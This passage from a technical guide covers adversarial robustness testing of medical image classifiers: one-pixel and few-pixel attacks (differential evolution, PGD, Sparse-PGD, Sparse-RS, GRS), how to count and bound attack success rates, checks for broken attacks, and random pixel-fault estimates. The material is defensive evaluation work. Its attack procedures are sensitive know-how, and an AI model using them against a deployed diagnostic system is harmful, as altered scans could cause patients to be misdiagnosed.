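| Retinal scans: diabetic macular oedema | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Retinal scans: drusen (deposits under the retina) | 3% | 3% | 3% |
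| COVID-19 X-rays, ResNet50: normal | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| COVID-19 X-rays, ResNet50: pneumonia | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| COVID-19 X-rays, ResNet50: COVID-19 | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| COVID-19 X-rays, DenseNet121: normal | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| COVID-19 X-rays, DenseNet121: pneumonia | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| COVID-19 X-rays, DenseNet121: COVID-19 | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |

Some of the success rates fall as the pixel budget grows, although the classifier's actual weakness cannot. A three-pixel budget includes every one-pixel change, because the other two pixels can keep their original shades. When the success rate on DenseNet121's normal X-rays fell from 18% with one pixel to 16% with three, the three-pixel search must have missed harmful changes in at least two images where the one-pixel search had succeeded. Extra pixels greatly increase the number of possible changes, but the search still had only 10,100 trials.

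In all three collections, making the classifier label a normal image as diseased was much easier than the reverse. A bias towards diagnosing disease may explain part of this. The pneumonia classifier recognised every pneumonia X-ray but only 65% of normal ones, so many of the normal X-rays it labelled correctly may have been close to the threshold. This does not explain the retinal result, because that classifier recognised every normal scan and the attack still changed the label of 62% of those it tried. In the retinal and COVID-19 collections, the criteria for success also differed by direction. An attack on a normal image could succeed with any of several disease labels, but changing a pneumonia X-ray's label to COVID-19 did not count as a success. The gap in those two collections is therefore partly a result of the experimental design.

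The success rate of one-pixel attacks on skin photographs ranged from 80% for dermatofibroma (a harmless skin growth) to 4% for ordinary moles. It was 41% for both benign keratosis and actinic keratosis, 32% for basal cell carcinoma, 16% for melanoma and 10% for vascular lesions. Of the 100 attacks on melanoma, 15 ended in a label that the study counts as normal. Tsai and colleagues concluded that changing a normal label to a disease label was easier here too. This happened in 83 of 300 attacks (28%), while the reverse happened in 61 of 400 (15%).

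However, 60 of the 83 came from dermatofibroma. Without that category, the normal-to-disease rate falls to 11.5%, below the rate for the opposite change. The collection has only 115 photographs of dermatofibroma, about 23 of them in the test set, so 100 attacks on test images must have reused some of them.

Tsai and colleagues scored candidate pixel changes differently for the last collection, because one X-ray can show several diseases. They compared the classifier's 14 scores with the 14 correct labels using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and searched for the one-pixel change that reduced the similarity most. They counted any change in the set of predicted diseases as a success, including the addition of a second disease to a correct first one. Under that generous definition, changing one pixel succeeded in 95% of attacks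 on normal X-rays and in 85 to 94% of attacks on X-rays showing each of four diseases.

In this collection, 95 of 100 attacks (95%) changed the classification from normal to disease, while 156 of 400 (39%) changed it from disease to normal. Normal-to-disease changes were therefore easier, as in the other X-ray collections. The study reports the opposite because it compares the counts rather than the rates. The team had also left normal X-rays out of the training data, which may have made the classifier unusually easy to push towards a disease. Its 95% rate is a poor guide to classifiers whose training data includes normal X-rays.

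### Starting with noise and removing pixels

Differential evolution normally needs a limit on the number of altered pixels before it starts. *Attacking medical images with minimal noise* (Wang, Wildgruber and Wang, 2024) describes a method that instead reduces this number as it runs, called decrease group differential evolution (DGDE). DGDE first adds random noise to the whole image until the classifier gets it wrong. It then looks for a smaller set of the altered pixels that still causes the error, and repeats this until it can find no smaller set.

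In tests on a ResNet-50 classifier with images of 224 by 224 pixels, DGDE ended up altering an average of 30 pixels in X-rays with emphysema, 18 in images of skin lesions and 11 in photographs of diabetic eye disease. The number for individual images ranged from 7 to 55 pixels, or about 0.01 to 0.11% of the image. The initial noise made the classifier miss the disease every time for emphysema and eye disease, but only 64% of the time for skin lesions. The noise worked much less well on healthy images, and when it fails, DGDE has no successful attack to reduce to fewer pixels.

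The final count is an upper limit on the smallest number of pixels needed. DGDE chooses each set of pixels from the previous set, so an early choice can discard the one pixel that would have been enough. Wang and colleagues write that DGDE changes fewer pixels than ordinary differential evolution, but they did not compare the two directly. Tsai and colleagues changed many diagnoses with a single pixel, though on different classifiers. DGDE suits a tester who wants a rough idea of how many pixels an attack needs before setting a budget, but it is less suitable for measuring the success rate at a budget already fixed in the threat statement.

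### Following the gradient

A tester with white-box access can use the gradient of the loss to calculate which way to change every pixel at once. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct diagnosis falls. The gradient has one entry per colour value, or one per pixel in a greyscale image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Computing it takes one forward pass through the network to get the scores and one backward pass to trace each pixel's effect on the loss.

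The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here L is the loss, y is the correct diagnosis, and ε is the whole-image limit. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On a linear classifier, this is the whole-image attack described earlier.

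On a deep network, the gradient may change before the pixels have moved that far. Suppose that the loss rises as a pixel brightens by two grey levels and then falls again. With a limit of four levels, FGSM jumps straight past the peak. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x + \delta, y))\right)$$

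The change so far is δ, and α is the step size. The symbol Π denotes projection, which brings any change outside the budget back to its edge. If the limit is four grey levels and a step brings a pixel's total change to five, projection reduces it to four. PGD also starts from a random change within the budget, so a tester can run it several times and count the attack on an image as successful if any run misleads the classifier.

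Zhong and Liu (2024) note in *Sparse-PGD* that multi-step methods perform significantly better than FGSM. FGSM is useful for a quick first look, but for a whole-image budget, the reported figure should come from PGD or a stronger attack.

### Using gradients to choose a few pixels

Gradients are less reliable for few-pixel attacks because they describe the effect of slight changes to a pixel, whereas a few-pixel attack may turn a black pixel white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured the resulting error on everyday photographs. For two networks trained to resist whole-image attacks, it examined the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted effect. The gradient predicted that altering one of these pixels would reduce the correct answer's lead by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the lead actually increased by 0.02 to 0.05.

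There is also the problem of choosing positions. The obvious adaptation of PGD, called PGD₀, takes a gradient step and then cancels all but the k largest changes. According to Zhong and Liu, it is very likely to get stuck on a poor set of pixels. Their own method, Sparse-PGD, separates where to change the image from how much to change it:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The array p holds a proposed change for every pixel, and the mask m holds a 1 for each pixel the attack alters and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying p and m position by position leaves only the chosen changes. Sparse-PGD updates p as PGD does, except that a pixel may take any value from black to white.

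The mask is harder to update, because its entries must be 0 or 1 and so can't change in small gradient steps. Sparse-PGD therefore keeps a continuous score for each position, adjusts the scores with the gradient, and sets the mask to 1 at the k positions with the highest scores. For example, if the budget is two pixels and the top three scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the mask selects the first two pixels. If the next steps raise the third score to 0.75 and leave the others unchanged, the third pixel replaces the second. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive steps and the attack has not succeeded, the method draws new scores at random.

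Zhong and Liu run two versions. The "projected" version adjusts the proposed changes only for pixels currently in the mask. The "unprojected" version adjusts them for all pixels, so that a pixel entering the mask already has a useful shade. Neither version is better on every network.

Sparse-PGD can also restrict an attack to a patch or row of pixels, to simulate threats such as a sticker on a camera lens. Zhong and Liu tested attacks limited to one row on a network that classified unaltered everyday photographs with 83.0% accuracy. A random search reduced accuracy to 54.8%, and Sparse-PGD reduced it to 5.2%.

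### Random search and Sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-RS, the random search in that comparison, is a black-box method that uses no gradient. It begins with k random pixels, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others chosen at random. It sets each new pixel to a random extreme, such as black or white, and keeps the swap only if it makes the classifier less confident in the correct answer. It replaces most of the pixels at each step early in the search and only one or two later.

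A search takes far fewer steps when it keeps only the changes that improve the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* considers a simplified case with an image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which would help the attack. The attacker may alter 20 pixels and needs at least 10 of the helpful ones. A search that swaps pixels at random and accepts every swap succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. The same search needs about 300 steps on average if it keeps only the swaps that improve the attack.

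Sparse-RS works even when gradients are misleading, but it is slow when they are informative. Zhong and Liu therefore combined it with both versions of Sparse-PGD in Sparse-AutoAttack. Each of the three methods runs for up to 10,000 steps, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. To save time, the later methods run only on images the earlier ones failed to break.

Zhong and Liu compared these attacks on everyday pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, allowing each attack to change up to 20 pixels. The table shows the robust accuracy under each attack of three networks trained to resist different kinds of attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the result from the better of the two versions in each case. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

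| Attack | Trained against PGD₀ | Trained against Sparse-PGD | Trained against small changes across the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| PGD₀ | 61.1% | 86.1% | 17.2% |
| Sparse-PGD | 27.3% | 81.7% | 5.8% |
| Sparse-RS | 4.9% | 61.8% | 10.5% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 4.5% | 61.7% | 4.9% |

A tester who used only PGD₀ on the first network would have concluded that it kept about two thirds of its correct answers, when it actually kept one in twenty. On the first two networks, Sparse-RS found far more errors than the gradient methods did. This is a sign of gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but the gradient does not lead to them. On the third network, Sparse-PGD was stronger. The main argument for running the combination is that a tester seldom knows in advance which of these situations applies.

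In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced a newer method, gradient-guided random search (GRS), which aims to get the same result from a single attack. GRS uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and whether to make each new one lighter or darker, but accepts a swap only if it reduces the correct answer's lead. When GRS was made to accept every swap, it failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images. GRS beat Sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 main comparisons.

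One of the networks was a standard ResNet-50 for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with the same basic design and input size as Tsai and colleagues' main classifier. With a budget of 20 pixels, its robust accuracy was 20.0% under Sparse-RS alone, 17.6% under Sparse-AutoAttack and 17.2% under GRS. Robust accuracy fell to 15.0% when an image counted as broken if either Sparse-AutoAttack or GRS broke it, so each attack had missed some vulnerable images. With a budget of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, robust accuracy was still 48.2% under PGD₀, compared with 2.6% under Sparse-AutoAttack and 3.3% under GRS.

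These attacks are practical to run on hundreds of images. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, Sparse-AutoAttack needs at most the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes per image, and GRS needs 30,000. At 1,000 forward passes per second, 500 images would take less than ten hours with Sparse-AutoAttack and just over four with GRS. A tester with white-box access and a budget of more than one pixel should run Sparse-AutoAttack, and add GRS if time allows.

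Sparse-RS is the better choice when the attacker has no access to the model's internals. It fits the contractor in the earlier threat statement, whose 10,000 queries are enough for a full run. If the contractor instead prepares the changes on a separate network, Sparse-PGD is stronger. Zhong and Liu made 20-pixel changes on one small network and applied them to another of a different design. The unprojected version of Sparse-PGD succeeded 56.7% of the time, and Sparse-RS succeeded 37.4% of the time.

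### Stronger tests of medical models

The medical results from 2020 to 2024 came from differential evolution and its variants, so they are best read as early lower bounds. Morshed and colleagues reviewed one-pixel studies up to February 2026 and found that medical work since 2024 has turned to larger images and to searches that need fewer queries. They also found very little testing of vision transformers, a newer type of network that many current image systems use, and warn that this gap is not evidence that transformers are either safer or weaker.

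A test from November 2025 shows that weak searches are still a problem. In *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*, Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-50 classifier of breast ultrasound images. A one-pixel attack made it misread 17 test images that it had previously read correctly. Setting a single pixel to black, to simulate a device fault, made it misread 29. A one-pixel attack can normally choose black, so the attack had probably missed at least 12 vulnerable images.

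The stronger few-pixel attacks might find more misleading changes, but the GRS study and Zhong and Liu tested theirs on everyday photographs and traffic signs, and their success rates do not apply to ultrasound or X-rays. Testers do not need these attacks to search for single-pixel changes. Trying black at every position of a 224 by 224 image takes 50,176 trials, which is less than a minute at 1,000 images a second. Anyone who reports a one-pixel attack on a medical classifier should run at least that check too.

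## Counting successful attacks and checking the test

When the search ends, the tester has two diagnoses for every image, one from before the attack and one from after it. The same pairs of diagnoses can produce a headline figure of 33%, 40% or 60%, depending on how the tester counts them. These figures mean little if the attack did not work properly, so the tester also has to check the test.

### One test, several headline figures

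Suppose a classifier labels 200 X-rays and gets 180 right. An attack then makes it mislabel 60 of those 180, which leaves 120 correct.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Share wrong after the attack | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Attack success rate | 60 / 180 | 33% |

The 40% includes 20 X-rays that the classifier misread before they were altered. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) excludes such images from the success rate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate as one minus the accuracy on altered images, which would give 40% here. The gap between the two rates widens as accuracy on unaltered images falls.

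The choice of measure can change which classifier ranks as more robust. Suppose a second classifier gets 140 of the 200 X-rays right, and the attack then makes it misclassify 28 of those. Its attack success rate is 20%, so it looks more robust than the first, but it ends up wrong on 88 X-rays (44%) instead of 80. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks on non-medical pictures of different sizes. The networks for small pictures were usually less accurate before the attack, but misleading them took larger changes. Under very small changes, the networks for large pictures could still get more right overall because they had started with higher accuracy.

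A tester who publishes all three counts (200, 180 and 120) lets readers calculate whichever figure they need. The tester should also explain what happened to the 20 X-rays the classifier misread before the attack. If the attack alters them too, it may accidentally change a few to the correct diagnosis. Four such corrections would raise robust accuracy to 62%, even though the attack had done just as much harm.

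### How much the figure could change by chance

Another 180 X-rays from the same hospital would probably give a success rate slightly different from 33%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated so that about 95% of such intervals would contain it if many testers repeated the study. The Wilson interval suits success rates well. It contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error for n images is

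$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for the two ends gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96. For 60 successes in 180, the interval runs from 26.9% to 40.5%. The lower end is easy to check: a true rate of 26.9% has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, and 1.96 of those added to 26.9% comes to about 33%. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many images.

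A simpler textbook interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate. It fails when an attack never succeeds, because the standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The rule of three works better in this case. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An attack that fails on all 300 images therefore has a true success rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 1.3%, mainly because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. When Tsai and colleagues recorded no successes in 100 one-pixel attacks on pneumonia X-rays, a true rate of 3% was still possible.

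These intervals account only for random variation in the choice of test images. They apply to the error rate under the attack the tester ran, not the worst-case error rate, so a weak attack can still produce a narrow interval near zero.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, which is doubtful if several come from one patient. Suppose that the 180 X-rays came from 60 patients, with three each. If the three always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 60 independent results and the interval widens to between 22.7% and 45.9%. If they are only partly alike, the usual correction divides the number of images by

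$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where m is the number of images per patient and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the 180 X-rays count as 90, and the interval runs from 24.5% to 43.6%. A tester who does not know ρ can resample instead: draw 60 patients at random with replacement, recalculate the rate from all their X-rays, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Repeated attacks on one image need the same care. The 100 attacks on dermatofibroma by Tsai and colleagues, which reused photographs, carry much less information than attacks on 100 patients.

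Some studies report the spread between training runs instead. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), which covers classifiers trained on little data, gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs. It cautions against treating them as formal measures of uncertainty. The spread between runs on the same test images cannot show how much the result would change with different patients.

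### Deciding which changes count

A tester can count any change of diagnosis as a success or only a change in one direction. Suppose 100 of the 180 X-rays show no disease and 80 show a collapsed lung, and the attack changes the diagnosis for 48 of the healthy X-rays and 12 of the diseased ones. The overall success rate is 33%, but the rate for missed collapsed lungs is 12 out of 80, or 15%, with an interval of 8.8% to 24.4%. The insider in the earlier threat statement wants the classifier to report no finding for collapsed lungs, so 15% is the correct figure for that threat.

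The overall rate also depends on the mix of patients. It would rise to 44% if 160 of the 180 X-rays were of healthy patients and the rates in each direction stayed the same. The average of the two groups' rates would be 31.5% whatever the mix. Mouton and colleagues similarly handle uneven categories by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category.

Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the decision threshold. Suppose an attack lowers the classifier's score for a collapsed lung from 0.62 to 0.48. The attack succeeds if the threshold is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.4. If the threshold is 0.65, the classifier had already missed the collapsed lung before the attack, so the tester leaves the image out of the calculation. The tester should use the threshold the hospital will use and fix it before the attack begins.

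AUROC measures how well the scores rank diseased cases above healthy ones. It needs no threshold, but it can miss serious damage. An attack that lowered every score by the same amount would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, even if every diseased patient's score fell below the hospital's threshold.

#### Several diseases on one X-ray

Chest X-rays often show more than one disease, so many classifiers give a separate yes or no for each. If changing at least one answer counts as a success, an attack on a classifier with 14 labels has 14 chances to succeed. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of changing, 51% of attacks would count as successes. A tester who instead required the attack to remove one named disease, or all the diseases present, from the classifier's answers would get a much lower rate from the same images.

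Ghamizi and colleagues propose a measure that gives partial credit. It takes the k diseases with the highest scores and calculates the share that match the top k true labels. If an X-ray shows three diseases and two of them are among the classifier's top three, the result is 67%. The team tested networks with 18 disease labels on samples of 5,120 X-rays, using PGD with a limit of one grey level and 25 steps.

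The value of k, the number of top labels counted, changed which network looked best. On X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a network trained on the same collection scored 13.8% on its top label under white-box attack, while one trained on the PadChest collection scored 8.3%. With the top three labels, the PadChest network scored higher, at 34.9% against 21.4%.

Many X-rays do not show three diseases, which weakens the top-three figures. If an X-ray shows only one, two absent diseases have to fill the remaining places among the "true" labels, and the definition does not specify which. The study reports that every network had an average AUROC above 0.79, but it does not give the top-one or top-three scores before the attack, so some of the differences between networks may have existed already.

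#### When experts disagree

To count a classifier's errors, a tester needs the correct answers, and these can be uncertain. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection, labels some diseases as "uncertain" as well as positive or negative. Software produced the labels in both CheXpert and the NIH collection. If a label is wrong, an attack may change the classifier's answer from that label to the right diagnosis, and the tester will still count the attack as a success.

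They suggest comparing the classifier's top few labels with the consensus among doctors. A more direct approach is to have several radiologists read the test images before the attack and to report the results for disputed images separately. Suppose the radiologists disagree about 18 of the 180 X-rays, and these account for 12 of the 60 successful attacks. The success rate among the undisputed images is then 48 out of 162, or 30%.

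#### When some errors are worse than others

A plain success rate counts a mix-up between two diseases with the same treatment as heavily as a missed collapsed lung. Ghamizi and colleagues tried to account for this with a score they call RISK. They used the NIH labels to calculate how rarely each pair of diseases appears on the same X-ray, then aimed the attack at the diseases least likely to appear with the classifier's original top diagnosis. RISK is high when the classifier gives the altered image high scores for those diseases. None of the usual measures correlated with RISK.

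How rarely two diseases occur together is a poor measure of the harm in confusing them, though. Diseases that seldom occur together can still need similar treatment, and a doctor may be more likely to question an implausible diagnosis than a plausible one. RISK also measures which disease the classifier wrongly suggests, so it is of little use for cases where the classifier finds nothing. A table that counts the images for each pair of original and post-attack diagnoses is more useful, because a hospital can use it to decide how much each error matters.

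### Signs that the attack did not work

A low success rate can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is broken. Several checks help tell these apart, and most need only a few extra runs.

#### Success should rise with the budget

The worst-case error rate cannot fall as the budget grows, though a weak search can make it appear to, as in some of the tests by Tsai and colleagues. If the budget lets every pixel change by up to half the range of values, an attacker could turn every image the same shade of grey. The classifier would give them all the same diagnosis and so misread every image from the other categories. If the measured success rate levels off well below what the grey images would achieve, the search is probably failing. If it is already close to 100% at the smallest budget, the tester needs smaller budgets to find where the damage begins.

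Ghamizi and colleagues ran into this problem when they raised the limit. The top-three score fell from 34.6% to 13%, as expected, but the top-one score rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. They suggested that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. A tester can prevent such reversals by counting an image as broken at every budget above the smallest one that broke it. Averages over several budgets, such as those in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, hide such reversals, so the tester should publish the result for each budget.

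*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) shows the expected pattern, with AUROC falling as the attack's limit rises. The researchers used one network to alter eye images and tested the images on another network of the same design, trained separately on the same data. The target's AUROC was 0.88 without an attack. Under PGD it fell to 0.72 with a limit of 0.01, to 0.31 with a limit of 0.03 and to 0.07 with a limit of 0.06. An AUROC of 0.07 means the network ranked healthy images above diseased ones almost every time.

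The same study shows that an attack can stop making larger changes even when the limit is raised. When PGD used a network of a different design to make the images, the target's AUROC fell to 0.50 at a limit of 0.04 and then stayed at about 0.49. The altered images' structural similarity to the originals (1 means identical) was 0.92 at each of the three largest limits. PGD's steps may have been too small or too few to reach those limits. Ten steps of 0.001, for example, can move a pixel by only 0.01, whatever the limit. A tester should therefore measure how much of the allowed change the attack used.

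#### Iterated attacks should beat one-step attacks

With full access to the model, PGD should find at least as many errors as FGSM, which takes a single step. If it finds fewer, the step size or the gradients are probably wrong. This check does not apply to transferred images, because an iterated attack can overfit to the network used to produce them. In eye-image tests by Bortsova and colleagues with two networks of the same design, FGSM did more damage at a limit of 0.02, lowering the AUROC to 0.29, compared with 0.51 for PGD. At a limit of 0.05, PGD did more damage, lowering the AUROC to 0.09, compared with 0.27 for FGSM.

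A similar check compares targeted attacks with untargeted ones, which accept any error. Every successful targeted attack also counts as an untargeted success, so a good untargeted attack should do at least as well. In the chest X-ray study, the attack aimed at unlikely diseases lowered the NIH network's top-one score to 2.69%, while the untargeted attack lowered it only to 13.78%. Ghamizi and colleagues present this as evidence that the risk-based threat is more severe. If both attacks had the same budget, the gap is also evidence that the untargeted attack was weak and that the NIH network was less robust than the 13.78% score suggested.

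#### Extra effort should find more errors

The tester should double the number of queries or steps and restart the search from different random points. If each restart succeeds on different images, the search is incomplete. If the extra effort finds nothing new, the search may have found nearly all the vulnerable images, or it may be stuck. Few-pixel attacks are especially likely to get stuck, so a success rate that levels off at a low value is a reason to try a different kind of search, or to compare the attack with an exhaustive one-pixel search on a few images.

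#### Checking the altered images

Some attacks exceed the pixel budget. Zhong and Liu note that two few-pixel methods, SparseFool and GreedyFool, do not strictly limit the number of pixels they change, and that their performance drops sharply under a strict limit. The tester should save each altered image in the format the hospital uses, reload it, count the changed pixels and run the classifier again. Saving rounds each pixel to a whole grey level, which can undo an attack that depended on fractions of a grey level.

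It is also worth checking whether the pattern of changes, and not just their size, caused the damage. To do this, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each set of changes to random positions in the image. In the PGD tests with two networks of the same design, the shuffled changes never lowered the AUROC below 0.84, even at the largest limit. With FGSM on a different network, shuffled changes at that limit lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.66, while the real attack lowered it to 0.32. Random noise of the same size would therefore have caused part of that attack's damage.

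### A success rate that barely changes

The simplest warning sign is a missing figure for clean accuracy. *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the April 2026 study that counts every wrong answer after the attack as a success, shows how much results can depend on that figure. The team ran seven whole-image attacks on four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, using tissue, skin and eye images from the public MedMNIST collection and chest X-rays from CheXpert. The limits on pixel changes ranged from 2 to 32 grey levels.

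The success rate barely changed over this 16-fold range. For convolutional networks, it stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for white-box attacks and between 75.5% and 79.0% for images transferred between networks of this type. For transformers, it varied even less, from 99.5% to 100% for white-box attacks and from 91.4% to 92.8% for transferred ones. The team concluded that the size of a change does not reliably predict whether an attack will succeed.

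However, the team used networks trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and did not fine-tune them (train them further) on the medical images. ImageNet networks normally choose among 1,000 categories of objects and animals. The study does not explain how the team converted their outputs into diagnoses, and a network that was never trained on labelled tissue slides should do little better than chance.

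If c is clean accuracy and s is the success rate among initially correct images, the share wrong after the attack is

$$1 - c(1 - s)$$

The table shows what this formula gives for a trained classifier and for one that is close to guessing.

| Success rate among initially correct images | Share wrong if clean accuracy is 90% | Share wrong if clean accuracy is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the attack does nothing) | 10% | 90% |
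| 20% | 28% | 92% |
| 50% | 55% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

With the trained classifier, the figure shows how well the attack works, but with the other it stays above 90% even if the attack does nothing, and it barely changes when the attack gets much better. A classifier that is usually wrong before the attack therefore produces a flat line near the top of the graph, much like the one in the study.

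This alone can explain the results for transferred images. If the convolutional networks were wrong on 75.5% of the unaltered images, the smallest attack could have produced its result without changing any correct answers, and the largest by changing only one in seven of them.

It does not fully explain the white-box results. At the smallest budget, the convolutional networks classified 24.5% of the transferred images correctly, so their accuracy before the attack was probably at least that high, unless the alterations happened to correct many errors. White-box attacks with the same budget left only 6.9% correct. These attacks must therefore have reduced accuracy substantially, and most of that reduction came at a limit of just two grey levels.

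The rest of the white-box curve may be flat because two grey levels were already more than the attack needed. Mouton and colleagues recorded a balanced accuracy of 88.55% on unaltered tissue images from one of the same collections, though at a smaller size. Their ordinary networks got almost nothing right at a limit of four grey levels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that a typical change of about 0.4 grey levels per pixel was enough to mislead an undefended ResNet50 on at least 90% of food photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. A study that starts at two grey levels could therefore miss the whole range in which the success rate rises.

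The experiment therefore does not support the claim that success is unrelated to the size of the change. The correlation between the two was only 0.03 across all 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and budget, but a correlation is close to zero whenever initial errors and overly large budgets keep one of the measures nearly constant. The AUROC figures from Bortsova and colleagues, who used trained medical networks and a range of limits, show a strong relationship.

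The chest X-ray results raise the same doubt. Transferred attacks on convolutional networks had a success rate of 52.8%, while attacks on transformers reached 100% in both settings. The second public version of *Beyond Attack Success Rate* suggests that convolutional networks that label several diseases at once may have some inherent robustness to transferred attacks, but Ghamizi and colleagues hold that such classifiers are much easier to attack. Tests on networks without medical training cannot settle the question, because a network that gives nearly every X-ray the same answer would look fairly robust if that answer matched about half the labels and completely vulnerable if it never matched.

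Neither version of the study reports clean accuracy in its text, tables or captions, and the study describes measuring accuracy only under attack. The team states that its code, datasets and experimental files are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. Anyone relying on the results should look there for predictions on unaltered images, or run the networks on those images, which takes one pass per image and far less computation than any attack.

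The study's advice to report image quality and the size of the change alongside the success rate is still sensible. To test the study's main claim, a repeat of the experiment would need to fine-tune the networks first, count only images they classified correctly before the attack, and add budgets below two grey levels. It should also include a budget of zero, where any success rate above 0% would mean that the count includes errors the attack did not cause.

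## Estimating the chance of error from random pixel faults

A failing detector element does not search for the pixel that would do the most damage. To estimate how often such a fault causes a wrong diagnosis, the tester draws changes at random from a distribution that describes the fault, and counts the errors. The probability that the diagnosis stays correct is the classifier's probabilistic robustness. For an image x with correct diagnosis y, it is

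$$PR(x) = P_{\delta \sim D}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big)$$

where f is the classifier, δ is the change and D is the distribution of changes, all of which stay within the perturbation budget. The random-fault error rate is 1 − PR(x), averaged over the images the classifier initially reads correctly.

### How the distribution decides the answer

A one-pixel fault in a 224 by 224 greyscale image has 50,176 possible positions and 256 possible shades, which makes 12,845,056 settings if the pixel's existing shade counts as one of them. Suppose that 128 of these settings make the classifier misread a particular X-ray. If every setting is equally likely, the probability of an error is

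$$\frac{128}{12{,}845{,}056} = \frac{1}{100{,}352}$$

or about one in 100,000. An attacker who tries every setting succeeds every time. For this X-ray, the random-fault error rate is therefore about 0.001% and the worst-case error rate is 100%.

Real faults rarely make every setting equally likely. The table shows the effect on two arrangements of the 128 harmful settings. In the first, any one of 128 pixels causes an error if it turns black. In the second, a single pixel causes an error if it takes any of 128 middle shades.

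| Fault | 128 pixels, each harmful when black | One pixel, harmful at 128 middle shades |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel, random shade | 1 in 100,352 | 1 in 100,352 |
| Random pixel, black or white | 1 in 784 | Never |
| Random pixel, always black | 1 in 392 | Never |
| A harmful pixel, random shade | 1 in 256 | 1 in 2 |

A dead detector element always gives the lowest reading, so the third row describes it best. In the first arrangement, a tester who used random shades instead would underestimate the risk by a factor of 256.

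The noise distribution also matters when noise covers the whole image. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested their ordinary network with three kinds of noise, each limited to 0.12 per pixel. The average probability that the network kept a correct answer was 47.07% under uniform noise, 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise.

The tester should simulate a fault where it arises, then run the image through the site's normal processing. For example, averaging greatly weakens the stuck pixel in the earlier threat statement, so simulating it as a black pixel in the network's input would exaggerate the fault.

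### Sampling and its cost

The simplest estimate comes from drawing N random changes, running the classifier on each altered image and dividing the number of errors by N. If the true probability of error is p, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

When errors are rare, the standard error of an estimate from N random samples is roughly 1/√(Np) of the true error probability p. Reducing this fraction to 10% requires Np = 100, or enough samples to produce about 100 errors. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million samples. At 1,000 images a second, the run would take about 28 hours for one X-ray and 19 months for a test set of 500.

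Showing that the probability of an error is below a limit takes less computing time than measuring it. By the rule of three, if 3 million samples produce no errors, the probability is at most about one in a million, with 95% confidence. Running that many samples takes 50 minutes per X-ray.

Sampling is often unnecessary for single-pixel faults, because an exhaustive search gives the exact probability in 3.6 hours per X-ray. The tester can use the resulting list of harmful settings to calculate the probability of error for any distribution of single-pixel faults, including every row of the table. Kügler and colleagues did something similar with their black-and-white drawings, treating the share of flips that caused an error as the average likelihood of an error.

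Much smaller samples per image may be enough to estimate an average over many images. The *PRBench* protocol draws only 100 changes per image. If the chance of error on an image is one in 100,000, the classifier will almost always get all 100 right. A sample of 100 is therefore too small to measure rare errors on a single image, but the average over thousands of images can still be precise.

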